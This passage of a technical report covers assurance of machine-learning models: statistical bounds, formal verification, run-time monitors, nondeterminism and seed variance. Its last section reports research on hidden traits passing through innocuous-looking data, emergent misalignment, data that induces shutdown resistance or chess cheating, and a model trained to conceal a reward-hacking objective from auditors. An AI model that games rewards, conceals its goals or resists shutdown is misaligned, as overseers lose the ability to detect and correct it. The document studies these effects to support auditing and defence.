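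For $n = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of weights, so reviewing the architecture cannot improve on this figure. A reviewer can use the data and the test log to check whether the formula's assumptions hold.

The figure applies only to the average error over all films. Even the program that clears every weld would get a low bound of 3.9 percent (2 plus 1.9) on the illustrative test set. For the 100 defective films alone, the same formula gives 13.6 points, so if the classifier found 95 of them, its true detection rate could be as low as 81 percent. An exact binomial calculation raises that lower bound to about 89 percent and is the better choice for this sample.

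The formula can also allow for repeated testing. If engineers fix $k$ candidates before seeing any test results, replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2k/\delta)$ gives a bound that holds for all of them together. With 20 candidates, the bound increases from 1.9 to 2.6 points. This correction is not enough if the engineers used one candidate's test result to design the next.

### Proving properties of the trained weights

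Statistical bounds always leave some chance of being wrong. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents an approach from Collins Aerospace that aims for mathematical guarantees instead. These formal methods go further than architecture review because they analyse the trained weights. Retraining changes those weights, so the proof has to be repeated, but a reviewer's findings about the architecture still hold.

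The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to look up which way an aircraft should turn. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. A reviewer can tell from the architecture that no weights could make a network output an instruction to climb, but whether it outputs a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead depends on the weights.

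*Reluplex* (2017) describes an algorithm that answered such questions. Each internal unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, so it is always in one of two states. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a set of linear equations. The algorithm searches for an input that breaks the required property and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, because checking all $2^{300}$ combinations would be impossible. Fixing about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. If the algorithm exhausts the possibilities without finding such an input, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

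The researchers tested ten properties. They proved that, within set limits, all 42 networks checked never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. For a property about distant, slower aircraft, the proof succeeded for 41 networks and ran out of time for four, after more than four days of computing in total. A different property failed for 35 networks, where the algorithm found inputs that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score although the other aircraft was far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous instruction. The property as written was stricter than necessary, so a reviewer should check the properties as carefully as the proofs.

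EASA and Collins Aerospace then tried formal methods on a model intended for industry, a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment for use in maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes this 2023 study, which showed how formal methods, with some statistical help, could check the network's stability, its robustness and parts of its intended behaviour. They concluded that the tools would have to handle larger models. Versions of this task became part of the yearly competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, and they include checking whether the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 percent.

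The table gives the results of the winning tool at the 2025 competition. "Disproved" means that it found an input that violates the property.

| Network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of a component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
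| Residual network for small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, for larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Three tools answered all the ACAS Xu questions, some of which originally took days, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The other rows show that size is not the only obstacle. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth of VGG-16's weights but use a more complicated type of layer, and the tools left many more questions about them unanswered. The rows are not directly comparable, though, because the organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer test, while some of the VGG-16 questions concerned changes to a single pixel.

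All the questions about photographs are local, in that each concerns whether the answer stays the same near one particular image. For the weld classifier, a tool might prove that changing any of the pixels by one brightness level would not cause a given flagged film to be cleared. That would be useful evidence of stability, but only for films the firm already has. Nobody can write the requirement "flag every crack" as a condition on pixel values, so there is nothing more general to prove. Cofer (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He thinks networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be approved up to level A, the most critical in aviation, but that vision networks are too large and their requirements too hard to state. EASA's present limit of level C is stricter, even for small networks.

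Verification tools can be wrong. One 2025 test set contained 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but two others reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. Rounding is also a problem because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tighter rules for checking counterexamples, but notes that many tools implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which no computer running the network uses. An assessor who relies on a proof should therefore repeat it with a second tool and test borderline cases on the plant's own computer.

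A second tool is becoming easier to get. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to create, in two months, the verifier that placed second among 13 tools in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check, so that who or what wrote the tool would matter less.

### Monitors, output limits and backups

Proofs cover so little of a vision model's behaviour that assurance depends heavily on the parts around it. Agogino and colleagues distinguish a model's architecture from the architecture of the component that contains it, which may also include filters, monitors and a backup. Most of these parts are conventional, so people can write requirements for them, trace the requirements to code and test the result.

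EASA suggests an arrangement that engineers call run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch control to a conventional backup. In Cofer's example, a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route around another aircraft, and separate software predicts where both routes would lead and selects one. Collins tried the system with an intentionally defective network, which is a good test for a reviewer to request because it shows whether the protection works when needed.

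For the weld classifier, an input monitor could reject films that are too dark, too pale or from an unfamiliar scanner. An output limit could prevent the model from clearing any weld on the critical list. A radiographer would be the backup. If the monitor sent 5 percent of 10,000 films a year for manual reading, and each took two minutes, the radiographer would spend about 17 hours a year on them (illustrative figures).

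A reviewer can find serious mistakes in such logic just by reading it. Under the routing rule used earlier to explain test coverage, a film goes to an inspector only if the scan is readable. An unreadable scan of a critical weld would therefore never reach a person unless another part of the system ordered a new scan. The reviewer can see this in one line of code, and should then ask what happens to the rejected scans.

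These protections have limits. Some monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are learned models and need the same review as the classifier. Even a perfect input monitor would not catch a crack that the classifier misses on an ordinary-looking film. Collins could supply a conventional backup because programmers know how to calculate a safe route. The weld firm has no such program for finding cracks, so its only real backup is a person, who has to read the film before the plant relies on the weld.

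## Allowing for randomness in training and use

If the weld firm trained its classifier again with the same films, code and settings, it would probably get different weights, and the new classifier would miss a somewhat different set of defects. Engineers call this non-determinism, but they also use the word for three other things, which need different checks.

| What people call non-determinism | Where it comes from | What it means for the weld classifier |
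|---|---|---|
| Identical training runs produce different models | Random starting weights, the order of the films, rounding on the training hardware | Each retraining misses different defects. |
| A finished model gives different numbers for the same input | Rounding that varies with the hardware, the software or the other inputs in the queue | The plant's computer may clear a borderline film that the firm's computer flagged. |
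| A program picks its output at random | A random number generator, used on purpose | Nothing, because the classifier only compares a score with a threshold. |
| Behaviour is fixed, but nobody can predict it | The complexity of the model | The same film gets the same answer, but people have to run the model to find out what it is. |

### Rounding and temperature zero

Computers store most of the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three digits could get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it started with 1,000 + 4, it would round 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order of addition. The AI company Thinking Machines added the same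 eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

A network adds long lists of numbers in every layer. To save time, a GPU splits each list into parts and combines the subtotals. The split can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many inputs the GPU processes together, so changing any of these can alter the last digits of the result.

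Tiny changes in score should rarely matter for the weld classifier, because they affect the decision only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold. Assessors can check this by running the 5,000 test films (an illustrative number) on the plant's computer, both one at a time and in batches, and counting the decisions that change.

In a language model, a tiny difference can grow. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. Chatbots usually make this choice at random on purpose. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

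$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at $T = 1$ and 88 percent at $T = 0.5$. At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

A model often gives different responses to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

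Thinking Machines traced the differences in output to the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, affects the order of the additions. Many engineers blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations for running a language model do not normally depend on which processor finishes first. When it rewrote the operations to keep the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

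Work in 2026 has made repeatable answers faster to produce but has also found other reasons that answers vary. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing a repeatable answer can force a whole batch onto slower operations, which cut throughput by 56 percent in one test. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the sizes of the calculations fixed, and its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than the batch-invariant method's. But *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could differ even when requests arrived one at a time, depending on whether the server reused stored calculations. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that repeatability has to hold across the whole serving system. A reviewer of a language model should record the server's batching and caching settings along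 with the hash of the weights, and test the model under those settings.

Deliberate sampling needs a separate check. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not control the rounding. If users will get randomly sampled answers, testers should ask each question many times. For example, if a model gave a dangerous answer 2 percent of the time, it would pass ten tries in a row about 82 percent of the time.

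### When fixed failures can count as random

Adelard writes in its 2026 study for the UK nuclear regulator that a learned model, like other software, gives the same output for the same input. Its failures are therefore systematic in principle. Adelard still considers it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can list the inputs that cause them. Adelard's 2021 study for the same regulator likewise assumed that the model stops learning before use, since its behaviour could otherwise change over time.

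Both descriptions can be right, because the randomness can come from the films. Suppose the weld classifier misses a fixed 5 percent of the defective films that the plant might produce. If the plant's defective films arrive like independent draws from that collection, each has a 5 percent chance of being one the classifier misses. Statistical treatment is then sound, provided the test films came from the same collection.

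Treating the classifier's misses as independent random events is unsound if the inputs are related or the conditions change. A new supplier's steel might produce a kind of crack that the classifier always misses. Someone who knows the model's weaknesses could also choose inputs to exploit them. Having two identical copies of the classifier read each film does not help, because both miss the same defects. Together they would still miss 5 percent of defects, not the 0.25 percent obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Adelard thinks that training the copies on differently ordered data might make them fail on different inputs, but that the effect is unpredictable. Mistakes in the training data could still affect every copy.

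### Why identical training runs differ

Some of the variation in training is deliberate. Engineers start from random weights, shuffle the images, alter them at random and use dropout because these generally improve the model. A fixed seed makes these choices repeatable, but *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes three other causes of variation that remain. Several loading programs running in parallel may deliver the images in a different order. The software may time several methods for the same operation and choose whichever is fastest at the time. Some training operations also add numbers in the order in which the processors finish.

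Pham and colleagues trained six image classifiers in 2,304 runs, grouped into sets of 16 with the same data, settings and hardware. In one set with fixed seeds, the largest network's overall accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent, but its accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent. The test set had only 21 camels, so that range is 8 to 19 correct answers. It was also the largest gap the researchers found in any category or software version they tried with fixed seeds. Still, two runs that looked identical on paper would have given very different results to someone who needed to recognise camels. The team also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 84 percent were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could cause such variation.

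Fixing the seed may not reduce the spread in scores much. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 runs that shared a seed with 50 that did not, and attributed 74 to 87 percent of the standard deviation in scores to GPU arithmetic. Rounding can have such a large effect because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a difference in the last digit affects every later step. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), by Summers and Dinneen, variation from low-level software can matter as much as completely new starting weights.

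Engineers can make training fully repeatable with enough care, as Coakley and Gundersen (2026) did in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* to study the effect of the seed alone. Repeatability helps assessors confirm where a model came from, but it does not make the model more typical of what the recipe produces. A firm that always uses seed 42 will get the same model every time, including any weakness that seed caused.

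### Equal test scores, different models

The same data, architecture and settings can produce many different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. Test results then can't be used to choose between them, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

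D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which models would be more accurate on pixelated images or under the other distortions tested.

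Two medical experiments in the same study used more realistic changes than badly pixelated films, which a plant could say it will never give its classifier. In one, ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on images from a camera that was absent from the training data, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. In the other, ten models for skin conditions varied more on some skin types than they did overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for one type, which made up a fifth of the test images ($p = 0.03$), but could easily explain the result for another. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory, and the evidence is too weak to show how common such differences are within the normal operating domain.

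*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) used four methods for estimating which parts of an input affect a network's answer, and found that models with similar performance may rely on different features. A reviewer who finds that one weld classifier ignores the wax pencil marks on the films therefore cannot assume that another classifier with the same score will ignore them too.

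### Ten versions of the weld classifier

Suppose the weld firm trains its classifier ten times, changing only the seed, and tests every version on the same 100 defective films. The versions miss between 2 and 9 of them. The table lists the illustrative results in order of total misses. Before the test, the assessors chose to examine cracks in thick steel separately.

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
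|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cracks in thick steel (12 films) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Other missed defects (88 films) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All missed defects (100 films) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The spread must come from training, because all ten versions were tested on the same films. An unusually easy or hard set of films could make all the scores too high or too low, but it could not make one version miss 2 and another miss 9 if the versions were identical.

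It is tempting to conclude that run 1 produced the best classifier. The totals do not support this. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the chance that a newly trained version misses film $i$. If misses on different films are independent, the number of missed films has variance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The ten versions miss an average of five films each. If every film is equally hard, each $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.05, and the number of films a version misses has a variance of 4.75 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The standard deviation of the ten observed totals is 2.0. Ten versions that would all find the same share of defects in the long run could therefore easily produce these totals. If so, the version that missed two films should miss about five of the next 100.

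Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that this happens with real networks. He trained a classifier of small photographs 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. He estimated that the variance in the networks' real accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in their test scores. But the real differences were larger when training was short or unstable, or when the test images differed from the training images. The weld classifier could be such a case, since it has few defects to train on and the plant's films may differ from the firm's. To find out, the firm would need to run all ten versions on a second set of defective films.

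The results for thick steel are different. The ten versions miss cracks in an average of 1.4 of the 12 films. If they were all equally good at finding these cracks, each would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing five or more, yet two did. Twelve films are enough to reveal a difference this large, but not the difference between a version that misses 15 percent of such cracks and others that miss 5 percent. Choosing the group in advance also matters, because someone who searches dozens of groups will probably find a large gap in one of them by chance.

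### What the recipe says about one model

The data reviewers may have confirmed that the training films include plenty of correctly labelled cracks in thick steel, but only eight of the ten training runs produced a classifier that finds such cracks. Evidence about the recipe applies to a particular model only as far as the models from that recipe agree. Here it would support a claim about most kinds of defect, but a claim about cracks in thick steel would need direct tests of the installed version.

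The firm might reply that it will install only one version, so it can freeze the weights, test that file, and ignore the models that other training runs might have produced. The test results are indeed evidence about the installed file, whatever those other runs would have produced. If the firm could test the file thoroughly in every condition that matters, the assessors would hardly need the other nine versions.

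The reply fails where tests are scarce. If the firm has no test films of pores in the thickest steel, for example, the assessors have to rely on the training data and settings, and freezing the weights does not show whether training used that data well. Retraining gives some indication, because the assessors can run all ten versions on unlabelled films from the plant and see where the answers differ, without waiting for anyone to find the defects.

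Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes. Jordan cites research in which two independently trained networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, however, pairs of models disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary images, although each was wrong on about 24 percent. On photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings, they disagreed on 51 percent and were wrong on 74 percent. If the labels are wrong or the data lets the models learn a shortcut, all ten weld classifiers may agree on the wrong answer.

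A mathematical proof also applies to only one model file. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, stopping each when its accuracy reached 99.4 percent. For each network and each of 100 images, they then tried to prove that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the network's answer. They succeeded for an average of 54 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

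Le and Cao object to choosing the network with the best result, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune. A valid proof holds for the images it covers however the firm chose the network, but the objection matters for other images. When they split the 100 images in half, the networks' results on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated for digits, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. A firm that picks its best version should therefore repeat the proofs on new images.

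### Running the retraining test

The weld assessors could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the file that the firm intends to install. Record its hash, the hardware, the software versions and the settings, and test that exact combination.
2. Write down the groups to compare, such as defect types, steel thicknesses and workshops, and how much disagreement would be unacceptable.
3. Retrain several times with new seeds and everything else unchanged, including the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Keep every result, including failed runs.
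4. Run the intended file and all the retrained versions on the same films. Compare the misses film by film and group by group, and check whether the intended file is unusual.
5. Where the versions disagree, collect more test films, improve the training data or send those films to a radiographer.

If each training run took ten hours, ten runs would take 100 hours on one machine and would probably reveal common variation but not rare failures. If one run in 20 produces a bad model, ten runs have a 40 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance requires 59 runs. Coakley and Gundersen trained each of their models 100 times, 18,600 runs in all, and warn that the usual three to ten runs give an incomplete picture. On average, one run in 100 was an unusually poor outlier among image classifiers trained from random weights, compared with almost three in 100 among models that forecast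 measurements over time. These outliers were far from the other runs but not necessarily dangerous.

Longer training can reduce the variation between runs. One image classifier had a gap of 11 points between its best and worst runs after ten passes through the data, and 1.2 points after 200. Average accuracy did not reliably indicate how much an image classifier's runs varied.

If the model's outputs are also random, assessors should separate variation between training runs from variation between samples, because drawing more samples from one model does not show how much the results would change if it were trained again. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image generator five times on data containing 1.21 percent unsafe images and five times on data containing none, then sampled from each model with five different seeds. Differences between training runs accounted for 6 percent of the variance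 in how often the models produced unsafe images with the first data set, and 55 percent with the second. The cleaner data lowered the unsafe rate, with a 95 percent interval of 16.7 to 18.8 percent, compared with 21.5 to 22.1 percent for the other data. The interval for the cleaner data seems too narrow, because its width matches a calculation that treats 25 measurements from five models as independent. Allowing for variation between training runs widens it to roughly 15 to 20 percent, which still supports the conclusion that the cleaner data lowered the rate.

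When a firm starts from a downloaded network, it can usually repeat only the fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. They found that both stages affected how much the models relied on gender stereotypes, so repeating only the fine-tuning would understate the variation. For the largest models, even one full retraining costs too much for a review.

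### Repeating the review after a change

How much of the review to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What the assessors should repeat |
|---|---|
| New processor, software library or batch size, with the same weights | Run the frozen file on all the test films and compare scores and decisions with the old ones. |
| New scanner or type of steel, with the same weights | Check whether the training and test films still represent the plant, and test on new films. |
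| New training films, corrected labels or new settings | Review what changed, retrain several times, and repeat every test on the new file. |
| Another run of the same recipe | Repeat every test on the new file. The earlier review of the data still applies. |

The last row is easy to overlook because nobody has changed anything on purpose. If the firm loses its weights and retrains, the paperwork will look the same, but the new classifier may be like the one from run 10 instead of the one from run 1.

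Run-to-run variation also makes improvements hard to judge. Suppose the firm adds 200 crack films and retrains once, and the new model misses three defects where the old one missed five (illustrative numbers). The ten earlier runs varied by more than that without any new films. The firm should instead compare ten runs with the new films and ten without. If the standard deviation is 2.0 in both groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $2.0\sqrt{2/10}$, or about 0.9. The firm could then be fairly confident that the new films helped on these test films if the average fell by about two misses or more.

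The new file may be unsafe to install even if its average performance has really improved. It may find three cracks that the old file missed but miss a large one that the old file always found. The assessors should therefore look at every defect that the old file found and the new one misses, and ask a radiographer how serious each would be.

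## Behaviour that a review of the data can miss

A model can learn something unwanted from data that passes every check in a careful review. This is a harder problem than wrong labels or shortcuts, because more of the same checks might not solve it. It matters less for the invented weld classifier, which can only produce a score, than for a language model, which can lie, give dangerous advice or cheat at a task.

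### What a sample reveals about a huge corpus

Suppose a reviewer draws a million documents at random from a corpus of a trillion (illustrative numbers). Each document has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the sample. If $K$ documents contain some kind of harmful content, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^K \approx 1-e^{-K/1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Harmful documents in the corpus | Expected number in the sample | Chance of seeing at least one |
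|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If a sample contains no harmful documents, the 95 percent upper bound on their share of the corpus is about 3 in a million, by the same rule as for labels. This corpus could therefore still contain about 3 million of them. The sample is much better at measuring common content. If 1 percent of the corpus were about medicine, the reviewer could estimate that share to within about 0.02 percentage points.

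One person working full time would take about eight years to read a million documents at one a minute, so an AI classifier would do most of the reading, and it could cover the whole corpus. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a trillion are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about a billion documents, 900 of them harmful. A random million of the flagged documents would have about a 59 percent chance of including at least one of the harmful ones, compared with 0.1 percent for a random million from the whole corpus. However, someone still has to know what to tell the classifier to look for.

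Small amounts of hostile data can implant unwanted behaviour in a model, so content too rare to appear in a sample may still matter. Some implanted behaviour is also provably hard to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Common and harmless-looking text can affect a model's behaviour too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A reviewer could easily estimate from a sample how much of a corpus discusses AI, but would have no reason to object to an individual story about a rogue computer.

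### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from the teacher even when the outputs seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal.

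van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician, had it continue 30,000 number sequences, and removed any answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instructions. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 percent.

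A reviewer would have struggled to find anything in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences generated by a teacher model that favoured pandas from those of a control, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The effect was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

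Subliminal learning seems to require a teacher and student with the same starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ collects the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

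$$\Delta w = \eta\, J^{\top}J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta w = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their slopes differ and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when they start from the same weights, the result covers only one small step and does not show that the student will move far enough to display the trait.

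The experiments fit this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer questions unrelated to counting. A student with the same starting weights, trained on those answers, improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, and to 59.8 percent in a stronger setup. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6 percent. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, and its control scored 9.3 percent.

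Dubiński and colleagues also showed that models can pass on more worrying traits. A teacher model with a strong tendency to cheat at chess generated number sequences. Student models trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with at most 10.9 percent for the original model and the control students. They present this as proof that such transfer can happen, not as evidence that it happens in commercial training.

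The type of fine-tuning also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on whether the test used the same opening instructions as the training. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with those instructions and in 12.9 percent without them. The effect may not be entirely an artifact of LoRA, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, a firm that trains all of its model's weights has less reason to worry about this kind of transfer.

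Researchers are also learning to find the hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the trait passes from teacher to student as a single direction in the model's internal activity, although Dubiński and colleagues found that one such direction reproduced only part of what their students had learned. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that approximately recovers the teacher's secret instructions from the data. The method also works on data that does not pass on the trait, so finding the instructions does not show that a student has acquired the trait.

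A simpler precaution for most reviewers is to ask which model generated each part of the data and whether that model started from the same weights as the model under review. The training records should contain the answers.

### Narrow data and broad changes

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's general behaviour after training on a narrow subject. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. On eight selected questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. This last result suggests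 that the harm came from what the examples implied about the assistant, not from the code itself.

A reviewer who understood security would probably have rejected this data, but might not have foreseen that it would make the model hostile. The notes to Qureshi's 2026 interview with Owain Evans, a researcher who worked on both discoveries, describe a harder case, in which the training data consisted of harmless personal facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as him. According to the notes, this data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

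Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced the effect in models from several developers and tried to predict where it would appear. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of $-0.73$ between distance and harm. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the model layer that worked best, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that activity before fine-tuning can predict which answers will go wrong.

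The format of the data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. Emergent misalignment can occur without a teacher that has the same starting weights, though the published cases involve further training of an existing model, including by reinforcement learning.

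### Can people predict side effects from the data?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to find 6,575 small data sets that look like ordinary training material but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. One set consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The search used one small model, but 72 percent of the data sets caused the same side effect in all five other models tested, so most of these effects do not depend on particular starting weights.

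Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the data sets and chose which of the eight behaviours each one caused. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing at random would have scored 50 percent, because most of the data sets caused several of the behaviours. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent. However, 67 percent of the data sets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would probably have done better than the researchers. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing.

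These results weaken the case for predicting a model's behaviour by reading its training data, but they do not show how often ordinary data has side effects. Ye and colleagues searched for surprising cases, many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when they trained again. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each data set. To predict such effects before training, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes running the data through the model, averaging the internal activity it produces, and adding that average while the model answers test questions. The answers may then show how training would change the model.

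### What auditors found with access to the data

The best-known evidence for data review comes from Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their known flaws even when this made the answers worse. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective.

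Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the model's objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity, and used unusual prompts to get it to reveal what it knew. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. The data was particularly useful because it included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. A team that found those documents had a strong clue to the objective, which number sequences or facts about soup would not have provided. The experiment doesn't show how much the data helped compared with the weights, because the team that failed had neither.

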